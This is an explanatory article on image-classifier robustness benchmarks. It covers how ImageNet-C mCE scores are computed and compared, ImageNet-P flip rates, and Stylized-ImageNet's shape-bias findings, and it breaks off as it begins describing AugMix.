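The weights matter much more for a method that targets one group. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) therefore reports every score twice, with and without the noise types. One test used 12 of the corruption types without the extra JPEG compression and set the ordinary ResNet-50's score to 1. Training on Gaussian noise lowered the overall score to 0.898, but the score on the non-noise types only fell to 0.991. The three noise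 types, which resemble the training noise, accounted for more than nine tenths of the improvement.

An average can also improve while accuracy on some corruption types gets much worse. On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues raised a network's average accuracy from 76.3% to 81.2% by training it on mild Gaussian noise, but its accuracy on the contrast corruption fell from 92.2% to 58.9%, and at the highest severity from 85.7% to 19.4%. Yin and colleagues explain such trade-offs by the scale of the patterns that a corruption changes. Noise and many blurs mainly affect fine detail, while fog and contrast mainly affect broad variations in brightness, and a network that has learned to ignore fine detail depends more on the broad variations. On ImageNet-C, with the corruptions computed in memory, Ford and colleagues' noise-trained InceptionV3 gained at least a point on nine of the 12 types they tested,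 including elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression, and lost only on fog and contrast.

Yin and colleagues also tested their explanation by training a network on images with added random noise that had the same mix of fine and broad patterns as fog. Accuracy on real fog images fell from 74% to 46% at the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C. How fine or broad a corruption's patterns are therefore does not fully predict which training will help, so results are still needed for each corruption type.

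Dividing each type's error by AlexNet's also weights the types, so a one-point fall in error on brightness lowers the mCE about 1.6 times as much as a one-point fall on impulse noise. The division is meant to make the types equally difficult, which it does for AlexNet but not for later networks. AlexNet's error is similar on fog (81.9%) and glass blur (82.6%), but ResNet-50's is about 54% on fog and 74% on glass blur. A newer reference would fix this only until the next generation of networks and would require recomputing every published mCE, whereas retaining AlexNet keeps the scale constant.

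The AlexNet weights probably make little difference to most comparisons, because the largest is less than twice the smallest. The relative mCE is more sensitive to individual corruption types. ResNet-50's 105.0 is the mean of 15 values, and it falls to 99.8 without the two highest, elastic transformation (146) and JPEG compression (132). The safe conclusion is that ResNet-50 and AlexNet lose about the same number of percentage points of accuracy on corrupted images, and a difference of five in relative mCE should not carry much weight.

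### Why published scores often cannot be compared

Papers that report an "mCE on ImageNet-C" can calculate it differently, partly because they use different reference models. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) and *DFM-X* (2023) both define the mCE with an unspecified baseline model instead of AlexNet. In *DFM-X*, a score below 1 means fewer errors than that baseline. Lopes and colleagues use AlexNet for the released ImageNet-C files, to match earlier work, and their own ordinary network for everything else, so the same ResNet-50 appears in one row of their results as both 0.753 and 1.00. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* follows a suggestion to use a baseline that is always wrong, so its mCE is the plain average error.

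These conventions give very different numbers for the same network. The values below are for the 2019 ResNet-50. The first two are published, and the others can be calculated from the published scores.

| Score | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| mCE with AlexNet as reference | 76.7 |
| Relative mCE with AlexNet as reference | 105.0 |
| mCE with the same ResNet-50 as reference | 100 |
| Average corruption error | 61% |
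| Average accuracy on corrupted images | 39% |
| Share of correct answers lost (approximate) | 49% |

A reader who mistook an average corruption error of 61% for an mCE of 61 would think that this ResNet-50 had overtaken ResNeXt-101. Some papers avoid this problem by reporting a second score beside the mCE. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives the average corruption error, and *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) gives the average accuracy. When a paper lists the CE for each type, readers can also calculate the model's error on that type by multiplying the CE by AlexNet's error. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors to six decimal places for the 15 types and the four extra ones.

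Papers also differ in how many corruption types they average over. Hendrycks and Dietterich use 15. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) and the Lp-norm paper use 19 on the small-image versions of the benchmark. The choice hardly matters for AlexNet, whose mean error is 78.9% over the 15 types and 78.1% over all 19, but it matters more for a network tuned on the four extra types.

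Some researchers test only at severity 5, which is common in work on test-time adaptation (updating a trained model on the unlabelled test images). This choice can change whether a training method appears to help. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary InceptionV3 with one trained on noise, using the released ImageNet-C files. On the contrast corruption, the noise-trained network was more accurate at severity 1 (63.9% against 62.5%), about equal on average across the five severities (35.8% against 35.9%) and less accurate at severity 5 (2.1% against 3.4%).

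The result also depends on whether the test uses the released files or corruptions computed in memory. In the 12-type test without extra compression, Lopes and colleagues found that noise training lowered ResNet-50's score by 10%. On the released files, with all 15 types, the score fell from 0.753 to 0.739, or about 2%. AlexNet's errors also depend on the version, so a score for images corrupted in memory has to use AlexNet errors measured on the same images. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* notes that slightly different versions of the test are in use and that it follows Yin and colleagues for both its AlexNet errors and its data preparation.

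Two papers can report different baselines even when they use the same 15 corruption types, the same severities and AlexNet as the reference. Hendrycks and Dietterich give ResNet-50 an mCE of 76.7. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a method of training on mixtures of edited images, gives an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 80.6. Both networks have a clean error of 23.9%. The *AugMix* baseline is slightly better on the three noise types, but six to nine points worse on all four weather types, defocus and motion blur, contrast, and elastic transformation. Lopes and colleagues report a third ResNet-50, with an mCE of 75.3 and a clean error of 23.6%. Differences in training or image handling must account for the gaps, but nobody seems to have traced the cause.

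The 3.9-point difference between the first two baselines is larger than several of the gains in the 2019 study. Replacing ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121 lowered the mCE by 3.3 points, and the multiscale designs lowered it by 3.1 and 3.4. These gains may be real effects of the design, but a different ResNet-50 baseline could have erased or doubled them. ResNeXt and the larger DenseNet gained 8 to 15 points, which is too much for the choice of baseline to explain. AugMix's score of 68.4 is 12.2 points below its own baseline but only 8.3 below the 2019 one.

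Some of the variation is chance. Siedel and colleagues trained the same network five times on Tiny ImageNet with the same recipe. The standard deviation between runs was 0.28 points for clean accuracy and 0.94 points for accuracy on corrupted images. For some of their other recipes, the standard deviation on corrupted images was about 2 points. Accuracy on corrupted images seems to vary more from run to run than clean accuracy, so a one-point difference in mCE between two networks, each trained once, is very weak evidence that one handles corruptions better.

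The most reliable comparison is between a method and a baseline that the same researchers trained themselves and tested on the same files.

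## ImageNet-P and the stability of predictions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion test, ImageNet-P, to measure whether a classifier gives the same answer to images that a person could hardly tell apart. An ImageNet-C score doesn't show this, since it depends on whether the classifier labels each degraded image correctly. They worried that erratic predictions undermine users' trust. Unstable predictions could also disrupt programs that alter an image in many small steps guided by a classifier, such as those that repaint a photograph in another style.

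Here a perturbation is a change much subtler than most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. For a set $\mathcal{E}$ of perturbations $\varepsilon$, the perturbation robustness of a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\right].$$

The formula compares the classifier's prediction on the altered image with its prediction on the original, and doesn't use the true label $y$.

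### How the sequences work

ImageNet-P has ten sequences for each validation photograph, one per perturbation type, and each sequence has more than 30 frames. The types are Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. The full set has at least 15.5 million images, about four times as many as ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich used only ten types to limit the size.

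In eight of the types, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before it. A translation sequence, for example, slides the photograph from right to left one pixel at a time, and a tilt sequence imitates a gradual change of viewpoint. The steps are so small that the later frames are still good pictures.

In noise sequences, every frame after the first is the clean photograph with a small amount of separate random noise added, so frames 12 and 13 have no more in common than frames 2 and 30. The test therefore compares each noisy frame with the clean first frame, while for the other eight perturbation types it compares each frame with the previous one. Comparing neighbouring noisy frames would also exaggerate the perturbation, since the difference between two independent noise samples is about 1.4 times as large as either sample.

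Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four more perturbation types for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and shear), as well as versions of the benchmark for smaller images. As classifiers improve, testers can make the benchmark harder by comparing frames two steps apart or by using sequences with stronger noise. The training rules are the same as for ImageNet-C, so random cropping is allowed even though it overlaps with translation.

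### Flip probability and flip rate

The flip probability (FP) is the share of comparisons in which the classifier's first guess changes. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, with $x_j^{(i)}$ as frame $j$ of sequence $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big(f\big(x_j^{(i)}\big)\neq f\big(x_{j-1}^{(i)}\big)\Big),$$

where $p$ is the perturbation type and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For noise, $x_1^{(i)}$ replaces $x_{j-1}^{(i)}$.

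A sequence of 31 frames gives 30 comparisons. If the prediction changes in three of them, the flip probability is 3/30, or 10%.

The meaning of the flip rate depends on which frame each prediction is compared with. Suppose the label changes at frame 11 and then stays the same to the end. In a translation sequence, where each frame is compared with the one before it, this is one flip out of 30, or 3.3%. In a noise sequence, where each frame is compared with the clean image, frames 11 to 31 all count as flips, which gives 21 out of 30, or 70%. If only a single frame in the middle has a different label, it counts as two flips in a translation sequence but one in a noise sequence.

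As with the mean corruption error, dividing a model's result on each perturbation type by AlexNet's result on the same type gives the flip rate. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average of the ten flip rates, usually written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

AlexNet's flip probability ranges from 4.9% on brightness to 30.1% on shot noise. A one-point change in flip probability on brightness therefore changes the mFR about six times as much as the same change on shot noise. These weights vary much more than those in the mCE. A method can lower its mFR noticeably by preventing a few flips on perturbations that rarely cause any.

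Hendrycks and Dietterich did not define a relative mFR because they found no natural way to do so. They also did not use the networks' predicted probabilities, since a 90% probability from one network may be much more reliable than the same probability from another.

### Top-5 distance

Some programs show several guesses, so the test also measures how much the list of the five highest-scoring categories changes. Let $\sigma(i)$ be the new rank of the category that previously had rank $i$. The distance between the two lists is

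$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big|\,i-\min(\sigma(i),6)\,\big|.$$

The formula adds up how many places each category in the old top five has moved, counting a category that drops out as sixth however far it falls. The 2019 paper writes this as a double sum with the same value.

| Change in the list | Distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Fifth and sixth categories swap | 1 |
| First and second categories swap | 2 |
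| First drops to third, second and third move up | 4 |
| A new category enters at the top and pushes the rest down | 5 |
| The five categories reverse their order | 12 |

The distance depends on the direction of the change. If the category that entered at the top disappears in the next frame, the distance is 9, because that category adds 5 and the four below it add 1 each.

Averaging the distance over all comparisons, dividing by AlexNet's average and taking the mean over the ten types gives the mean top-5 distance (mT5D).

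### The 2019 results

On scaling sequences, ResNet-18's top prediction changes in 15.6% of pairs of adjacent frames, or nearly five times in a sequence of 31 frames. The top-5 distance between adjacent frames averages 3.6, almost as much as when the top class drops to third. The table lists the stability scores beside the mCE.

| Network | Clean error | mFR | mT5D | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
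| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 66.9 | 78.6 | 88.9 |
| VGG-19 with BN | 25.8% | 65.1 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 72.8 | 87.0 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 58.0 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 56.4 | 76.8 | 73.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 46.9 | 69.5 | 66.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 52.4 | 74.2 | 68.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 43.2 | 65.9 | 62.2 |

Stability improved a great deal from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, whose mFR of 43.2 means that its top prediction changes less than half as often as AlexNet's. Much of this improvement may come with better accuracy, but the two are hard to separate without a relative score. The mT5D improved less than the mFR for every network in the table, so the lower-ranked predictions remained less stable than the top one.

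A classifier that is more robust to corruptions is not always more stable. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better mFR, mostly because its predictions are steadier when the photograph shifts or changes size. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 lowered its mCE by 7 points but raised its mT5D from 78.6 to 80.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that batch normalisation made the network less robust to perturbations. The top-5 distance supports this, but the mFR improved slightly, from 66.9 to 65.1. The normalised network's predictions flipped less on six of the ten perturbation types, including both kinds of noise, and more on zoom blur, translation, rotation and scaling.

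The multiscale networks that lowered the mCE did not noticeably improve stability. Stability training, which raised the mCE, lowered the mFR only from 58 to 57 in its best version, even though it trains networks to make stable predictions.

### Why tiny changes alter the label

A barely visible change can alter the label if the image already lies close to the boundary between two categories. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (2026) states this exactly, using the raw scores, or logits, that a network gives each category before converting them to probabilities. The margin $\gamma$ is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits on the clean image. If a perturbation changes the logits by the vector $\Delta$ and the label flips, then

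$$\gamma\le\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

The predicted label changes only if another category's score reaches that of the top category, which starts at least $\gamma$ higher. The rise in the other category's score and the fall in the top category's score must therefore add up to at least $\gamma$, so the vector of these two changes has Euclidean length at least $\gamma/\sqrt{2}$.

For example, suppose a network gives "toucan" a logit of 5.0 and "pelican" 4.8. Lowering the first by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 produces a tie. If the logits were 12 and 5, each would have to change by 3.5, or 35 times as much. The bound holds for any classifier, whether or not its top category is correct.

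It also suggests that flips are unevenly spread, with predictions flipping often for some images and never for others. The mFR hides this because it averages over all images. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, therefore measures both the share of altered copies on which the answer changes and the share of images with at least one change. Suppose 100 images have 30 altered copies each, and the answer changes on 300 of the 3,000 copies, which is 10%. If the changes are spread evenly, with three per image, the share of images with a change is 100%. If ten images account for all the changes, it is 10%.

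### Making predictions steadier

Part of the instability under translation comes from how networks shrink their internal grids. If a layer keeps every second value, moving the photograph by one pixel changes which values it keeps. Smoothing the values first reduces this effect. On the ImageNet-P leaderboard that Hendrycks and Dietterich published with their code, a ResNet-50 with this smoothing has an mFR of 51.2, compared with 58.0 for the ordinary network and 37.4 for one trained with AugMix.

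*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) shows that a network can become much steadier under one perturbation without losing accuracy. It redesigns a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, to respond consistently to shifts. After a random shift by whole pixels, the ordinary version kept its prediction on 83.7% of validation images and the redesigned one on 99.2%. For half-pixel shifts, the figures were 82.0% and 98.7%. Accuracy was almost the same, at 70.4% for the ordinary version and 70.5% for the redesigned one. The results can't be converted into flip rates because the shifts are random rather than one pixel per frame.

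Adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a defence that Kannan and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a network on pairs of photographs and their adversarial copies, with a penalty when the two sets of logits differ. Engstrom and colleagues bypassed the defence the same year, but in 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich found that, surprisingly, it made predictions more stable. They tested a publicly available ResNet-50 that had been fine-tuned with ALP on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet-P, the flip probability fell by 41% and the top-5 distance by 40%, with gains across noise, blur, weather and digital perturbations. The 41% is a relative decrease, so it would turn a flip probability of 10% into 5.9%.

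A plausible explanation is that ALP directly trains a network to give similar outputs for nearly identical images. An attacker needs only one harmful direction among thousands, so a network can be easy to attack and still be much steadier under ordinary changes. But the evidence comes from one network on images 64 pixels wide, and the 2019 paper reports no accuracy for it, so some of the added stability may have come with more mistakes.

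### A stable prediction can be wrong

A classifier that labels every picture "toucan" has a flip probability of zero, but it is right on only one ImageNet validation image in 1,000. Real networks can also make stable but wrong predictions, in less obvious ways. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides pairs of clean and perturbed images into five groups according to the network's predictions. The counts below are invented and cover 100 images.

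| Group | Clean answer | Perturbed answer | Images | Counts as a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | right | right | 68 | no |
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | 8 | yes |
| Correction | wrong | right | 3 | yes |
| Changed error | wrong | a different wrong answer | 5 | yes |
| Persistent error | wrong | the same wrong answer | 16 | no |

Accuracy falls from 76% to 71%, while 16% of the labels change. The five-point fall is the difference between harmful flips and corrections, so it misses much of the instability. The flip count penalizes a correction as much as a harmful flip and ignores persistent errors. If the network had kept its wrong answers on the three corrected images, the label-change rate would improve to 13%, even though accuracy on the perturbed images would drop to 68%. An mFR is therefore hard to interpret without accuracy measured on the same frames.

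*Alias-Free ViT* includes a score that combines the two properties, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every shift in a fixed grid. For whole-pixel shifts, the ordinary transformer scored 50.9%, so almost 20 points of its accuracy depended on the object's position in the frame. The redesigned version scored 69.9%.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have used ImageNet-P much less than ImageNet-C. The leaderboards on the project's page list ten entries for ImageNet-C and three for ImageNet-P, counting the baseline in each. The project was last changed in August 2022. Papers from 2025 and 2026 rarely, if ever, report an mFR on ImageNet-P itself.

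The small-image versions are still used, mostly as additional test images. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained many networks on CIFAR-10 with different settings and looked for quantities, computed from the original training data, that predict how much accuracy a network will lose on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P. Quantities that predicted the results on clean test images did not reliably predict those on the altered ones. The paper's main scores are accuracy gaps rather than flip rates. Nakai and colleagues also caution that the frames of a sequence are not independent samples, so 30 comparisons on one photograph provide less evidence than comparisons on 30 photographs.

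*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) uses CIFAR-10-P and CIFAR-100-P to test cascades, in which a small network handles the easy images and passes the rest to a larger one. It describes sequences of 30 frames and six perturbation types, including fog, which is not among the ten in ImageNet-P. Tests with the "-P" suffix therefore don't always use the same perturbations.

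File size is probably one reason for the limited use. The download page for Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, lists files of 2.9 GB and 18.3 GB. The smaller file is the right size for 19 corruption types at five severities, so the larger one must hold the perturbation sequences. Another likely reason is that accuracy is simpler to report and more obviously matters to users.

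Researchers still study stability, but often with their own measures. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examine networks that output an embedding, a list of numbers describing an image, instead of a label. They apply nine kinds of edit at several strengths, all of them also corruption types in ImageNet-C, and measure the radius of the smallest ball that encloses the embeddings of all the copies. A radius of 0 means that every copy has the same embedding, and a radius of 1 means that the embeddings spread evenly in all directions. Across six models from OpenAI and Meta, vision transformers had smaller radii than ResNets of similar size trained in the same way. Like the flip rate, the radius can be calculated without labels, but in these tests average classification accuracy on the edited images was also roughly a linear function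 of it.

Wei and colleagues used a classifier's responses to corrupted copies of images to predict which images it would misclassify when they were photographed from a screen or a print. They took images that the classifier had labelled correctly and ranked them by the average probability it gave the true category on the corrupted copies. Across 44 classifiers, the riskiest 20% of images contained 67% of the failures on mildly degraded screen photographs and 45% on mildly degraded prints. When images were ranked by confidence on the clean image alone, the riskiest 20% contained 58% and 36%.

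## Stylized-ImageNet: training on images with swapped textures

Stylized-ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which a program has repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a ResNet-50 trained on both these images and the ordinary ones had an mCE of 69.3, compared with 76.7 after ordinary training. Nothing else they tried on a ResNet-50 helped as much. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues introduced the images in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) to show that image classifiers rely on surface texture and can learn to use shape instead. They attributed the gain in robustness to shape, but later experiments have mostly pointed to a different cause.

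### The cue-conflict test

Texture here means a repeating surface pattern, such as fur or a crowd of identical bottles, and shape means an object's contours, including those inside its outline. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both indicate a cat, so Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which they disagree, such as a cat with elephant skin. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures, each set spread evenly over 16 broad categories, to make 1,280 pictures by style transfer, which redraws one image with the colours and surface patterns of another. They only used source photographs that all four of their test networks labelled correctly.

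Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

The score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. There were many such answers, because both people and networks found a substantial share of the pictures hard to recognise.

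People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Ten other people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shape and pick the texture.

The networks may behave this way partly because classifying ImageNet images doesn't require shape. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from small patches of the image. With patches 9 pixels wide, a BagNet had the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time.

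### How the program repaints a photograph

To make texture useless as a clue, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet with a fast form of style transfer called adaptive instance normalisation:

1. Pick a painting at random from a collection of 79,434, crop it to a square and shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. Pass the photograph and the painting through a trained network and keep the feature maps, the grids of values that one of its layers computes from each image.
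3. Give each feature map of the photograph the mean and standard deviation of the painting's corresponding map.
4. Use a second network to turn the adjusted maps back into an image.
5. Keep the photograph's original label.

If $x$ is a feature map of the photograph and $y$ the matching map of the painting, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, step 3 computes

$$x'=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y).$$

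The formula shifts and rescales each map as a whole, so its high and low values stay in the same places. The large contours of the object therefore remain, while its colours and surface come to resemble the painting's. A strength setting $\alpha$ controls how far the adjusted maps are blended with the original ones. Geirhos and colleagues used the full strength, $\alpha=1$, and repainted each photograph only once. They had made the cue-conflict pictures with a slower method of style transfer, so a network could not do well on that test just by learning the quirks of the program that made its training images.

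Local texture is of little use for classifying the repainted images. When trained and tested on them, a BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached a top-5 accuracy of 10.0%, while a ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training on the repainted images alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

### Corruption results by recipe

Geirhos and colleagues compared three ways of using the images. One network trained only on the repainted images. Another trained for 45 passes on the repainted and ordinary images combined, a set twice as large. The third was the second network trained for 60 more passes on ordinary images. All three began with the weights of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. The average corruption error in the table is calculated from the published scores.

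| Training images | Clean error | Average corruption error | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 60.8% | 76.7 |
| Repainted only | 39.8% | 60.6% | 77.3 |
| Both | 25.4% | 54.8% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary | 23.3% | 58.5% | 73.8 |

The network trained only on repainted images has the 81% shape bias, but its mCE is no better than the ordinary network's. Corruption raises its error by about 21 points, compared with 37 for the ordinary network, but its high clean error cancels the advantage.

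Training on both sets lowered the error on 13 of the 15 corruption types and raised it slightly on zoom blur and brightness. Pixelation and the three noise types account for about half of the total gain. The network trained on repainted images alone did much worse than the ordinary one on zoom blur and defocus blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it came to depend on sharp edges because paintings contain so much fine detail. Further training on ordinary images brought the clean error of the network trained on both sets below the ordinary network's, but lost 4.5 of the 7.4 points of improvement in mCE.

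Hendrycks and colleagues later repeated the combined training from scratch for their comparison with AugMix. They set the strength of the repainting to 0.5, which lowered the mCE by a further 0.6 points. The mCE fell from their higher baseline of 80.6 to 73.3, a gain of 7.3 points that is nearly as large as the original one. Clean error rose from 23.9% to 27.2%, more than twice the increase in the original study. Some of that difference is probably because the 2018 network had already been fully trained on ordinary images before it saw a repainted one. The similar gain in mCE suggests that this earlier training was not what made the 2018 network more robust.

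Stability improved only slightly in the same comparison, with a mean flip rate of 55.0 against 57.2 for the baseline. Adding the repainted images to AugMix lowered its mCE further. Other researchers have applied the method to object detectors, and Mintun and colleagues retested it on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C.

### Does reliance on shape make the network robust?

Geirhos and colleagues argue that corruptions distort shape less than texture, so a network that uses shape should cope better. But repainting both makes texture useless as a clue and shows the network objects in many different colours and surfaces. That variety alone might teach the network to ignore changes in appearance, as other kinds of data augmentation do.

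Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tried to separate the two effects. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet categories, first using several kinds of altered image, then using those images together with ordinary photographs. One kind was the edge map, a black-and-white drawing of an image's contours produced by an edge detector. All the networks classified about 87% of clean images correctly, so differences in general accuracy can't explain the results.

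The table's shape and texture columns give the number of answers that matched each cue on 100 cue-conflict pictures, and the shape bias is calculated from these counts. The last column is the average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types.

| Altered training images | Shape | Texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
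| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Edge maps keep the contours, remove the texture and add no variety of style. Training on them quadrupled the number of shape answers but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by almost three points. Painting over the same edge maps, which adds varied textures, raised accuracy by almost ten points. The network trained on the blended images, which also contain the photograph's own texture, was the most accurate on corrupted images, though only the ordinary network gave fewer shape answers. Styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles on otherwise natural-looking images produce the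 robustness, and that the shape bias is a by-product.

Counting shape answers ranks the networks differently from the ratio that Geirhos and colleagues use. By that ratio, training on repainted photographs gives the strongest shape bias, which weakens the claim that the edge-map networks were more shape-biased and less robust. Mummadi and colleagues also cut images into 16 patches and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape but keeps the local texture. The edge-map network classified 28% of these images correctly and the network trained on repainted photographs 36%, which supports the claim that the edge-map network depended more on shape. On either measure of shape bias, edge maps raised the bias without any gain on corrupted images, and the blended images gave the best accuracy with a modest shape bias.

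In the second stage of training, errors on edge maps, repainted or not, counted for only a hundredth as much as errors on photographs, because a larger weight reduced accuracy on clean images. Repainted photographs had full weight, which may account for part of their lead. The difference in weight can't explain why repainted edge maps did so much better than plain ones, since both had the same weight.

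The pattern was much the same with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. On 200 categories, training on repainted photographs raised accuracy on corrupted images from 35.8% to 52.4%. Training first on edge maps gave more shape answers (337 instead of 273 out of 880), but accuracy was only 47.7%. Nobody seems to have run the full set of comparisons on all 1,000 categories.

These experiments are good evidence that a stronger shape bias is not enough to make a network robust. Relying less on texture may still be necessary, since every network in the table that beat the ordinary one on corrupted images also gave far fewer texture answers.

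Mummadi and colleagues froze nearly all of an ordinary trained network's weights and adjusted only the scale and shift values in its normalisation layers, using images with one type of corruption. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 43% to 77%, and on speckle noise from 61% to 83%. Adjusting the same values on repainted photographs raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. This method trains on the test corruptions, but the results suggest that the network had already learned robust and shape-based features and had given them little weight.

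### Shape bias without repainting

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a network can learn to favour shape without repainted images. Training a ResNet-50 with colour distortion, blur, noise and gentler cropping raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% and lowered its clean accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%. Gentler cropping helps because standard crops often contain only a small part of an object, which hides its overall shape. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but nearly all of that gain was already present when shape bias reached 48.7%. The study can't show whether the added shape bias helps on ImageNet-C, because the training used blur and noise, which are among the benchmark's corruptions.

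*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared networks trained with many different augmentations. As shape bias rose, robustness to changes of style usually improved, but robustness to ImageNet-C's noise corruptions got worse. The paper advises against increasing shape bias to make models robust. Because the augmentations also differ in many other ways, this trend is weaker evidence about causes than the edge-map experiments, but it agrees with them and suggests that the effect of shape bias depends on the corruption.

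*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) still treats shape bias as a cause of corruption robustness. It cites the 2018 result and proposes new training methods that aim to improve robustness by strengthening shape bias.

### Problems with the measure

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) also questions whether the cue-conflict test measures what a network relies on. It argues that the test's images spread the borrowed texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an unfair weight, and that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

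In their own test, Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured the share of accuracy that remained. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a smoothing filter suppressed texture, and 83% when the image was shuffled in a coarse grid of nine patches. It kept only 28% with a finer grid of 36, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, while people kept 76%. They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape. The texture result deserves some caution because, by their own measurements, the filter left about half of the fine variation in place at nearly the same setting. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% with the finer grid, so training can change this dependence considerably without repainted images.

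Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagree about which texture a cue-conflict picture shows. Agreement among 88 participants was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People's preference for shape may therefore come partly from textures they couldn't identify.

Kim and colleagues also object to the ratio itself. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture. This happened to some extent in Mummadi and colleagues' experiment, where training on repainted photographs raised shape answers from 11 to 34 and cut texture answers from 39 to 2. If the texture answers had stayed at 39, the shape bias would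 have been 47% instead of 94%.

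## AugMix: training on mixtures of simple image edits

AugMix varies its training images with simple edits such as rotating or shifting a photograph, whereas Stylized-ImageNet needs a style-transfer network and a collection of paintings. For each training photograph, AugMix averages several edited copies into one picture and trains the network to give similar predictions for the original and the average. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that this lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and also reduced its clean error. Stylized-ImageNet reached an mCE of 73.3 in the same tests. They left out edits they thought overlapped with ImageNet-C, but some of the remaining edits still produce pictures much like the test images once AugMix blends them, so the score is harder to interpret than this exclusion suggests.

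### How AugMix builds a picture

The nine edits come from AutoAugment, an earlier method in which a program searches for the edits that give the best accuracy. Five edits rotate the picture, shift it horizontally or vertically, or shear (slant) it horizontally or vertically. The other four change its colours. Posterizing reduces the number of brightness levels, solarizing inverts all values above a threshold, autocontrast stretches the values to fill the full range, and equalizing spreads them out so that dark and light values are about equally common.

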